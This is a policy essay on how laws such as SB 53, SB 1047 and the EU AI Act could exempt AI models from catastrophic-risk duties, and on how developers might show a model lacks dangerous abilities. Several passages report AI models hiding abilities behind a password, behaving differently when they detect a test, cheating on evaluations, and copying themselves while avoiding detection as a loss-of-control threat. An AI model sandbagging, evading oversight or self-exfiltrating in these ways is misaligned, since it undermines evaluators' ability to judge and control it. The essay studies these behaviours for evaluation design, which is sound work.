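The choice of baseline can matter more than the adjective. SB 53's carve-out for public information does not count information that is available only from other foundation models. The July FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, has a similar carve-out, but its definition also limits the weapons category to "assistance that is not publicly available," without ruling out assistance available only from other models. If three downloadable models already explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer of a fourth could argue that its help is publicly available. A court might read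 the carve-out and the definition together and reject that argument. If it didn't, each dangerous release would strengthen the same argument for the next model.

The phrase "material catastrophic risk" is also redundant, because the definition of catastrophic risk already includes the word "material." Courts usually try to give every word some effect, so a developer could argue that the legislature meant to excuse risks that were catastrophic but not material enough. A drafter can avoid this by describing the harm directly instead of using the defined term.

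### When exclusion saves more than it risks

A rough calculation helps to show how strict the test should be. Suppose covering a model costs $5 million in testing, staff time and outside review, and the catastrophe in question would do $1 billion of damage. Coverage is worth its cost if:

**reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm > cost of coverage**

Dividing $5 million by $1 billion gives 0.005, so excluding the model is worthwhile only if coverage would reduce the probability of the harm by less than 0.5 percentage points.

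The calculation depends on how much coverage reduces the risk, which can be much less than the risk itself. If a model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of damage and coverage would prevent one such catastrophe in ten, coverage reduces the risk by 0.2 percentage points. That reduction is worth $2 million, which is less than coverage costs, so the calculation favors exclusion. But it would be wrong to call the model incapable of causing that damage. The calculation can show that the paperwork isn't worth its cost without showing that the model is safe.

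The result also changes greatly with the size of the harm. The last row of the table values each death at $13 million, roughly the U.S. Department of Transportation's figure. The last column assumes a set of reduced duties costing $500,000.

| Harm | Break-even reduction, full duties | Break-even reduction, reduced duties |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in damage | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| $10 billion in damage | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
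| 1 million deaths | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 26 million |

A version of the same calculation shows how sure a decision-maker should be before excluding a model. Suppose a wrongly excluded model has a 4% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and coverage would prevent half of such cases. A mistaken exclusion then costs $200 million on average. Excluding the model to save $5 million is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is below 2.5%, so the decision-maker should be at least 97.5% sure. If the damage were $1 billion, 75% would be enough. If it were a million deaths, the acceptable chance of a mistake would be about 1 in 52,000, and no test of an AI model can support that much confidence.

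All of these inputs are guesses, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate them. The answer depends most on the largest harms, whose probability is least certain. The $1 billion figure is also the bottom of SB 53's range for property damage, so it understates the average harm from the events the law addresses. The calculation leaves out some benefits of coverage, such as helping officials learn what new models can do. The developer shouldn't choose the numbers, because it pays for coverage while strangers would bear most of the harm. The calculation is more useful to a legislature deciding how demanding to be than to a company deciding whether its own model qualifies.

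### SB 1047's exemption

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), is the nearest thing to a worked American precedent. Early drafts let a developer make what the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis called a "positive safety determination" about a covered model. In April 2024, the bill renamed this a "limited duty exemption."

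The new name was more accurate because the exemption lifted duties and did not certify that the model was safe. Before starting training, a developer could decide that a model qualified if the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to allow for a reasonable safety margin and for changes after training. Derivative models did not qualify.

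Under the bill, a hazardous capability was, broadly, the ability to enable mass casualties with a weapon, or at least $500 million in damage through a cyberattack or autonomous crime, in a way that would be significantly harder without such a model. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The test therefore disregarded safeguards and took further training into account, which is the sensible reading of "incapable." It also depended on what the model added, not on whether the harm was possible at all.

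Because the decision came before training, a developer had to predict abilities it couldn't yet test. But a company well behind the leaders only had to point out that its model was behind the best models known not to be hazardous, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He considered this an excellent way to avoid burdening harmless models and complained that critics had willfully misrepresented it.

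Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, narrowed it in June 2024. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, the amendments limited coverage to models that cost more than $100 million to train and replaced the "reasonably exclude" standard. The amended bill required "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. Auditors use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence. The change probably made the exemption easier to get, because a developer only had to be reasonably sure that a model met this condition, rather than rule out the possibility that it didn't.

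Amendments proposed in committee in the California State Assembly eliminated the exemption before the month was over, as one of several changes meant to "clarify and strengthen" the bill. The exemption was probably also easier to give up because it had drawn heavy criticism and because the new $100 million minimum already spared most of the small developers it was supposed to help.

*Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay that broadly explained and defended the bill's approach, called the removal sad because it raised costs without improving safety. The essay is right about the costs, because a developer could still argue that a weak model needed few safeguards but had to do so in a full safety and security protocol. A late version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* required developers to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years, and to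 let the Attorney General see it.

The claim about safety is less convincing. Under the exemption, a developer judged its own model before training it, and a wrong judgment removed most of the duties that might have exposed the mistake. After the change, a developer that misjudged its model would at least have left a detailed record. A better amendment would have kept the exemption's definition of ability, moved the decision to after training, and kept some reporting.

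### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

The EU has an exclusion in force, which *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes as a waiver from the AI Office. Under Article 52, a provider can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics." The provider has to persuade the Commission, so the model stays covered if the evidence is unclear.

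On a natural reading of "specific characteristics", a provider can't get a model excluded by showing that its residual risk is low, because a filter on the developer's server is not a characteristic of the model, and neither is a small number of customers. But the Act does not explicitly rule out arguments from low residual risk, and a provider could argue that refusals trained into the weights are part of the model. A drafter who borrows the phrase should add that safeguards don't count, whether they are trained into the model or added around it.

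"Systemic risk" is harder to reuse. The Act defines it as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who drafted the Code of Practice called this the core of the definition and said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. A provider can therefore argue either that its model is harmless, as the video company would, or that its model is no longer among the most advanced.

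The second argument has little to do with whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A language model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is well behind the frontier in December 2026. If it can help someone make a nerve agent, the existence of ten other models that are better at this does not make it any less dangerous. The Illinois General Assembly recognized this when it found that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk.

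Excluding models because they are behind the frontier could make the exception the normal result. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 77 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. If 20 of them are at the frontier, providers of the other 57 would have at least some basis for seeking exclusion under Article 52, and the Commission would be using individual exceptions in place of a higher threshold.

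A provider whose argument succeeds still has the Act's duties for any general-purpose model provider, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. It is exempt only from the extra duties for systemic risk, but those are the ones that involve testing for catastrophic harm and reporting serious incidents.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU also has a way to reduce a developer's duties while keeping the model covered. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. In broad terms, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and must not introduce a materially different way of causing harm. The developer must also know of no difference in design, abilities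 or safeguards that would increase the risk. The developer compares the models separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

The reference model must normally have gone through the Code's full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. A model that was on the market before the chapter was published can also serve, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know the reference model well, which is easy with its own models but difficult with a competitor's unless the competitor has published the weights.

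Kodama and Chen note that a model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluator. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample for developers to adapt, also drops the requirement for a full reassessment every six months if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer may not have to publish summaries of its framework and model report.

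*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models together, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and plans to release them all. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and it applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it doesn't have to repeat the full assessment for Sonnet. This is a good use of a comparison, since fully assessing a weaker model from the same family would probably reveal little more.

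But the example also shows that a "similarly safe" model can still have dangerous abilities. Opus may be safe because of its safeguards, and a smaller model with the same safeguards could qualify despite having a dangerous ability of its own. That is tolerable under the Code because the model remains covered and its developer must keep the safeguards working. The test would be far too loose if passing it ended those duties.

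### Thresholds that work as exclusions

California has no exclusion procedure, but a large developer can get much of the same effect through its safety framework. The framework must apply to all of the developer's frontier models, but the developer sets the capability thresholds. If a model is below all of them, the framework may require no special safeguards or further testing.

A model reaches the cyberattack threshold in METR's sample framework when it can solve, half the time, problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose two developers have equally capable models that can solve 12-hour problems half the time. One must add safeguards because it adopted METR's threshold, but the other set its threshold at 40 hours and need not. Both can comply fully with SB 53. The second developer has in effect excluded its model from the most important parts of the law without applying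 for an exclusion or meeting a burden of proof.

A framework can also limit how often a developer must assess a model's risks. An earlier version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* required a risk assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model needed another only if they had meaningful new capabilities or "a material increase in performance." This reasonably avoids repeated work, but the developer decides what counts as material, and a series of small updates might never trigger a new assessment.

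This kind of exclusion is less harmful than a formal one, because the second developer has to publish its 40-hour threshold and a summary of its assessment. Outsiders can compare the threshold with those of other companies and object. But a reader has to notice what the framework leaves out, and SB 53 gives officials no power to require a lower threshold.

The July FRONTIER Act also leaves the thresholds to the developer, but it provides more checks. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, and these must address how developers identify their thresholds. The agency could use that power to set a minimum standard for the thresholds. The framework must also explain how the developer uses a third party to assess whether a model will exceed the thresholds, although that assessment doesn't test whether the thresholds are adequate.

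The bill's independent verifiers would judge a developer's safeguards by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage would pass easily, since the expected damage is $1 billion. Whatever its merits for approving safeguards, that standard should not be used to decide exclusions, because a useful model can be very dangerous.

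Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE AI Act, the government rather than developers would set the safety standards that models have to meet. That would make it much harder for a developer to exclude a model by choosing a high threshold.

### Comparing the tests

| Test | What the developer has to show | Can safeguards help? | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 exemption, early 2024 drafts | No hazardous capability, even after further training | No | Few |
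| EU AI Act, Article 52 | No systemic risk, because of the model's characteristics | Probably not | Ordinary duties for general-purpose models |
| EU Code, "similarly safe or safer" | No more risk than a reference model | Yes | Most of the Code, including incident reporting |
| SB 53 and July FRONTIER Act thresholds | Ability below the developer's own thresholds | Depends on the framework | Published framework, assessment summaries, incident reports |

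An absolute test assesses whether the model could help cause the listed harm. It addresses the danger directly, but it takes a lot of evidence, and experts may disagree about how much ability is enough. A comparison with a reference model takes less work and is more repeatable, but it only shows that the new model is no more dangerous than the reference model, so any mistake in the reference model's assessment carries over.

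Small permitted increases can also add up over successive comparisons. If each model may score 2% higher than the one before and then becomes the reference for the next, the tenth model may score about 22% higher than the original, though no single step would look important. A drafter can prevent this by requiring every new model to be compared with one that passed a full assessment of its own.

Some comparisons suit one duty but not another. METR's sample framework requires strong security only for models at least as capable as some model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense as a rule about theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. It would be a poor test for exclusion because the free model may itself be dangerous.

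The remaining choice is whether to lift all of the law's duties for an excluded model or only some. Lifting all of them saves the most money, but it also stops the reports that could show the exclusion was wrong. As a middle course, METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* suggests that developers well behind the leaders run low-cost evaluations while their models are below a threshold for general ability, and take on fuller testing and safeguards once a model passes it.

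Reduced duties are the better default for any model above 10^26 FLOP. If they cost $500,000, the video company would pay about 0.2% of what it spent on training and $4.5 million less than under full coverage, and officials would still hear about a theft or an incident. The case for total exclusion is stronger under a threshold as low as 10^25 FLOP, where $500,000 is about 3.6% of a $14 million training run, but even there it's hard to see why a developer shouldn't report a serious incident.

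### A model clause

The following clause excludes a model from a safety-framework law's fuller duties and keeps the basic ones.

> (a) The agency may reduce a developer's duties for a covered model if the developer's evidence reasonably excludes the possibility that the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind. (b) The developer must show this for the model with all safeguards removed, and with the tools, computing and further training that a skilled outsider could foreseeably use, including any further training that uses up to 1 percent of the model's training compute. (c) A model materially contributes to harm if it causes the harm by acting without meaningful human oversight, or if it makes the harm significantly more likely, more severe or easier to cause than public sources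 other than foundation models would. (d) The evidence must leave a margin for errors in testing and for foreseeable improvements in tools and training methods. (e) The developer may rely on a comparison with another model only if that model met this test in its own full assessment. (f) The reduction applies only to the version of the model the developer assessed. The developer must still secure the weights, report incidents, keep its evidence, publish a summary of its reasons and avoid false statements about the model.

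Paragraph (a) describes the harm instead of using the term "catastrophic risk," which avoids the question of what a second "material" would add. It restores SB 1047's original standard because, given the break-even figures, believing that the model is probably harmless is not enough. The word "reasonably" means the standard does not require certainty. The agency *may* grant the reduction, so the model stays covered if the evidence is evenly balanced.

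Under paragraph (b), the video company can qualify, but the developer of the nerve-agent chatbot cannot, however good its filter is. The 1% figure gives the developer and the agency a definite amount of training to test. This amount is a minimum, so the general wording about foreseeable training still applies if someone finds a method that needs only 2%. A legislature should expect to revise the figure as training methods improve.

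Paragraph (c) fixes the baseline for added risk and stops developers from citing one another's models to justify an exclusion. It treats autonomous harm separately because comparing that harm with what public sources offer makes little sense. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers on its own, it doesn't matter whether a textbook describes the same attack. The word "significantly" still leaves room for judgment. The agency could clarify the term with examples for each kind of harm, which would be easier to update than the statute.

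The margin in paragraph (d) comes from SB 1047. Suppose experts agree that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 50% on a test of weapons-related problem-solving. A model that scores 46%, with a possible error of six points, should not qualify for exclusion, while one that scores 10% might. The margin must also allow for people finding better ways to use the model after the test.

Paragraph (e) keeps the main advantage of the EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule, which is that a developer can use one fully assessed, harmless model to clear smaller models from the same family. The developer can't use a model that is safe only because of its safeguards, since that model would have failed paragraph (b), and can't build a chain of comparisons in which each model is a little more capable than the last.

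Paragraph (f) is written on the assumption that some exclusions will be wrong. Securing the weights limits the harm from a mistake, and incident reports and a public summary give outsiders a chance to find it. Because the reduction applies to only one version, the video company can't add a language model to its product next year and still rely on the old evidence.

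## Gathering the evidence that a model is incapable of catastrophic harm

To exclude a model under a clause like the one above, a developer has to show that the model could not materially contribute to a catastrophe, even without safeguards and after further training. The developer can't test this with a real attack, so it has to infer the answer from how the model performs on harmless tasks.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "inability argument" for an argument that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. To gather the evidence, a red team, whose members try to think like attackers, lists the ways someone could use the model to cause one. The team then designs *proxy tasks*, which are safe tasks that any model able to carry out those plans could also do. If the model fails these tasks even after being trained on them, it probably can't carry out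 the plans.

Arguments that monitoring will stop misuse or that a model reliably behaves well can't support an exclusion, because they concern safeguards and behavior rather than what the model is capable of.

### Listing the threat scenarios

The evidence should cover at least the harms listed in the law, and company practice is a guide to what to add. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and finds that the threats they most commonly cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Automated research is not on SB 53's list, but a model that can do it might help build a successor that causes one of the listed harms.

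"Cyberattack" is too vague a threat to test a model for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives three specific scenarios: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. The developer can then work out which capabilities a model would need in each scenario.

| Risk | Example scenario | Ability needed | Possible proxy task |
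|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A novice produces a known pathogen | Fixing laboratory problems that manuals don't cover | Find the error in an expert's unpublished, harmless protocol |
| Other weapons | A small group makes a nerve agent | Guiding purchases, production and repairs | Troubleshoot a harmless synthesis of similar difficulty |
| Cyberattack | An AI agent steals $1 billion from a bank | Finding flaws and turning them into working attacks | Attack an isolated copy of real software |
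| Loss of control | A model in internal use copies itself elsewhere | Long-term planning and avoiding detection | Complete a hidden side task in a monitored test |
| Automated AI research | A model builds a more dangerous successor | Designing, running and correcting experiments | Fix real faults from past research |

The evidence needed depends on whether the model would act alone or help a person. If it has to act alone, the developer only has to show that it can't do at least one essential step. If it is helping a person, that person may be able to do whatever the model can't, so the developer has to show that the model gives no significant help at any stage. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum suggests testing a model's ability to generate ideas, help acquire materials, help design a weapon, help release it and carry out biological research by itself.

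Each weapon type needs its own evidence, because failing a virology test does not show that a model is bad at chemistry. OpenAI uses its biology tests as indicators for chemical risk too, and Anthropic did no dedicated chemical-weapons red-teaming for its two mid-2026 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. That may be reasonable for a model that will have safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons, but it is not enough to justify an exclusion.

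The red team should also consider the model as part of a larger system. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) points out that several models could together exceed a risk threshold that none exceeds alone.

### Screening with cheap general tests

Full testing is expensive, and some models are so limited that it would be wasteful. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers well behind the leaders, uses three conditions to identify them:

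- The model scores below a set level on every one of several general tests, such as question answering, mathematics and programming. The levels are conservatively below the best models of early 2024.
- It scores well below human experts and those same models on inexpensive tests of dangerous subjects.
- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

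If a model fails any one condition, the developer moves to full testing. The template leaves the exact scores blank but gives reference points. On BioLP-Bench, which tests the ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4% and GPT-4o scored 20%, so a developer might set its limit at 10%.

The data condition matters because a model can be poor at mathematics and conversation but very good at designing proteins, a skill that general tests would miss.

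A general language model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will almost never pass this screen. Its training used more than twice the compute of GPT-4o's, and training methods have improved since then. Above the American threshold, the screen is mostly useful for identifying other kinds of models, such as those that produce only video.

### Running specific tests

OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in July 2026, show what happens when the screen is inconclusive. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. It reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process on its own. The table gives the best score by any of the three models.

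| Test | Level it informs | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | High | 31% | 55.5% |
| 108 questions on errors in published protocols | High | 54% | 43.5% |
| 60 questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | High | 80% | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.0% |
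| Predicting how well altered virus shells package | Critical | 0.600 correlation | 0.529 |

The models passed three of the four thresholds for High, so OpenAI treated all of them as High. A developer that had run only the test on published protocols would have concluded that they were not High. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on a single evaluation.

The models did not reach the threshold on any of the three tests for Critical, and OpenAI concluded that they did not need to be treated as Critical. The result for virus shells depends heavily on where OpenAI set the threshold. A simple method using a freely available protein model scores 0.288, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, scored almost twice that. Anthropic uses a related test from the same company, Dyno Therapeutics, but considers a model notable once it beats the simple method by reasoning alone. The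 tests differ in other ways, including how much data the model receives, so the scores are not comparable. But a developer writing an exclusion rationale should explain why its threshold corresponds to danger, and should set the threshold before seeing the results.

### Eliciting the model's full ability

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't bring it out. Under the METR template, a task therefore counts as beyond a model only if the model still can't do it after the kind of effort a malicious actor with the weights and code might make to get it to succeed. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include a commitment to make this kind of effort in testing.

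Refusals are the simplest thing to correct for. OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-5.4 scored 65% on the test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, but 83.8% if every refusal counted as a correct answer. The threshold was 80%, so whether the model reached it depended on how refusals were counted. Counting them all as correct gives an upper limit on the model's score. A better method is to test a version without refusal training alongside the ordinary versions, as Anthropic does, and to report the highest score.

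The tester should then give the model tools, more time and more computation for each answer. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, with up to 16 points for each flaw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an average of 9.62 points when the model made one uninterrupted attempt. When the testing software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early, the average was 10.14, about 5% higher.

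Other changes matter much more. According to the title of a July 2026 OpenAI post, as listed by ConductAtlas, enabling two settings tripled OpenAI's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* surveyed improvements that developers make after initial training, such as better prompting and tool use. Most of them raised benchmark scores as much as using more than five times the training compute would have, and some as much as using twenty times the compute.

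Further training provides the strongest evidence that a model lacks an ability. Clymer and colleagues call training on worked examples the gold standard for inability arguments, because a model that still fails after seeing how to do a task probably can't do it. The examples have to be good, however. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover the ability, but training was less reliable when only poor examples were available.

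A developer can tell that it has done enough elicitation when further effort stops raising the model's score. If the last three methods raised the score from 12% to 18% to 27%, the developer has not found the model's limit.

### Testing what people can do with the model

Some questions require tests with human participants. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly give some people access to the model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups do.

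Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports one such trial, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 points either way. But a person who writes a good plan may still fail to make the weapon in the laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, but the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In a combined estimate, the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet-only group's, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

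The trial found no clear evidence of uplift, but its results are compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success. A developer should not cite a result like this as proof of inability. The developer needs a trial large enough to exclude any uplift that would matter. That trial must also test the model in question, since participants in this one had models from mid-2025.

If the legal baseline is public sources other than foundation models, the organizers have to block the comparison group from using chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Otherwise the study will compare one model's help with another's.

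### Why failed attempts are weak proof

Suppose a model tries to carry out an attack 300 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

**(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01**

Even a 1% success rate would produce about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts, and an attacker who can run many copies of a model may easily make that many attempts. If a model fails every trial in a large test, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate.

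| Failures, with no success | 95% upper bound on success rate | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | 2,800 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The row for nine failures comes from a real test, in which the security company Irregular assessed whether GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved none of the nine hardest challenges, which is compatible with a success rate as high as 28%. It solved 4 of the 67 challenges at the next difficulty level down.

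These bounds are too low because attempts are rarely independent. If the 300 attempts were 30 tries at each of ten tasks, and the model fails a given task for the same reason every time, the developer has only ten independent results, and the upper bound on the model's success rate on a new task is about 26%. More attempts also don't help if the tasks are unlike what an attacker would do.

Running more trials is impractical for very severe harms, because a developer would need about three million failures to bring the bound down to one in a million. The developer can learn more by testing the model on much easier tasks that an attack would require. If a model fails 300 beginners' programming exercises, it is very unlikely to hack into a bank. Failing 300 attempts at the hack itself is weaker evidence, because the model may be missing only the last step.

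Partial scores can show that a model is able to carry out part of an attack even if it never completes one. In Anthropic's ExploitBench results, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no complete attacks but averaged 4.18 out of 16 points. The more capable Opus 5, released 24 days later, produced 99 complete attacks.

### When a model recognizes a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and perform differently than it would in ordinary use. This weakens low scores as evidence of the model's abilities much more than it weakens high ones. Solving a hard problem shows that the model can do it, even if it detected the test, but a failure may reflect low effort rather than inability.

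Outside testers found some signs of this in GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, saw evidence that the model suspected it was being tested in 3.2% of samples in one sabotage evaluation and 9% in another. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that Sol mentioned being in a test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of the previous model. The fall is hard to interpret because Sol may have been less aware of being tested or may only have mentioned it less often. Apollo also gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly and found no drop in accuracy, which is mildly reassuring.

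Cheating by a model can also make a test result unreliable. METR measured how long a software task Sol could complete by itself, but it detected so much cheating that it did not consider the result a robust measure of the model's ability.

A developer can reduce the doubt by training the model directly on the test tasks, which makes it harder for the model to hold back. The developer can also check whether the model scores unusually low on dangerous subjects compared with harmless ones of similar difficulty. If doubt remains, the rationale should give the low scores less weight and rely more on other evidence, such as the model's training data.

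### Adding a margin

A developer can easily underestimate the margin that the model clause requires for testing errors and later improvements. Suppose the dangerous level is 50% on a test of 100 questions, and the model scores 20%. Its true rate could be about 28%, allowing for chance. If the developer's last round of elicitation raised scores by a third, allowing for another increase of that size gives 37%. If the developer also expects better tools to raise scores by another third while the model is in use, the figure reaches 50%, which leaves no margin.

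The growth rates are assumptions, and the developer should base each one on how fast scores have risen on that kind of task, since the rates can differ greatly. On the virus-shell test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, compared with 0.528 for its predecessor. On the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor.

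Long tasks need a larger margin because errors compound, so a moderate improvement in a model's ordinary reliability can make it much more dangerous. If an attack has five steps and the model manages each one half the time, it completes the attack about 3% of the time. If it improves to 80% on each step, that rises to about 33%.

METR's template also limits how long a conclusion lasts. A developer repeats the full tests at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it tested.

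### Writing down what would prove the conclusion wrong

Before filing the rationale, the developer should list the findings that would overturn it, with numbers where possible. For example:

- an outsider gets the model above 30% on the weapons-related test;
- someone trains a dangerous ability into the model with less than 1% of its original compute;
- a better-designed trial finds that novices with the model succeed at least 1.5 times as often;
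- the model takes part in a real incident that requires an ability the developer thought it lacked.

This makes it harder for the developer to dismiss unfavorable evidence later. New evidence can change a published judgment. For example, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

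### How laboratories argue that a model is below a threshold

Laboratories make this kind of argument in their system cards, though usually to decide which safeguards a model needs rather than whether to exclude it. They don't always require the same level of confidence. In 2025, OpenAI determined that o3 and o4-mini were below the High threshold for every risk it tracked. Later that year, it treated GPT-5 as High in biology, although it wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The GPT-5 approach is the right one for exclusions because it resolves doubt in favor of caution.

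To show that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI had it search for flaws in widely used and well-defended software, sometimes for days. Sol found credible flaws and turned some into parts of an attack, including one part that its predecessor had failed to develop, but it did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI attributed this failure to Sol's poor judgment about which leads to pursue, and concluded that the model was High but not Critical.

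This is fairly good evidence, because the targets were real and the model had a lot of computation. But OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations give only a "lower bound for potential capabilities", and that more prompting, training or time could reveal more. By the end of September, OpenAI (2026) had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that threshold by developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Astra is a different model, so it doesn't prove the July judgment wrong, but it shows how soon after a finding of "not yet" a developer may release a model that reaches the threshold.

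OpenAI applied Sol's result to the two smaller models in its family, Terra and Luna, because they did worse on related cyber tests. That is sensible for cyberattacks, but applying a larger model's results to smaller ones would be riskier as a general rule. Terra scored highest of the three on the test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, although OpenAI thinks the differences on that test may be noise.

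Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons is whether a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop them. On automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and sometimes better. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 weaker in this area and below the threshold.

Its reasons included a small experiment in which models had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a close relative. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other, and it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

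The experiment is more realistic than a short test, but it consisted of only three runs. If the two models were equally good and exactly one run was going to succeed, there would be a one in three chance that it was the Mythos run. The failure also looks like one that better elicitation, such as clearer instructions, might fix. Because Anthropic had concluded that Opus 5 did not advance the frontier, it did not run uplift trials or expert red-teaming that might have tested that conclusion. The argument may be good enough for choosing safeguards, since Opus 5 kept strong ones, but it would be too weak to justify excluding the model from the law.

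Anthropic used to rely on tests that a model would have to pass before it could substantially speed up AI research. Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of these tests, so they no longer show that a model is below the danger level. Anthropic instead relied mainly on its staff's experience that Opus 5 "does not seem close" to replacing its researchers, and on internal measures that it only partly publishes. This evidence may be the best available, but outsiders can't reproduce it.

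All of these arguments start with a finished model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that other industries don't work this way. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. The same reasoning suggests that an exclusion rationale should include records of what the developer trained the model on and why. If a model has never seen chemistry text, a reader has reason to expect it to fail chemistry tests.

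### A video and speech model

Suppose the video model from the earlier example, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, also produces speech. It solves none of 300 beginner programming exercises and does no better than guessing on science questions. The company makes four claims.

| Claim | Does it hold? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It can't find or exploit software flaws | Yes, for the model as trained | Tests after further training |
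| It can't escape control or automate AI research | Yes, for the model as trained | The same tests, with tools |
| It can't help anyone make a weapon | Not yet shown | Expert review of laboratory videos and training data |
| It can't contribute to a billion-dollar theft | Not as stated | Trials with a capable AI agent |

The programming result is strong evidence because the exercises are much easier than an attack. Further training is hard to deal with because the 1% of the original compute that the model clause specifies is enough to train a 33-billion-parameter language model on 10 trillion tokens from scratch. If the company used that much compute to teach its video model to program, it might succeed, but the ability would come almost entirely from the new training.

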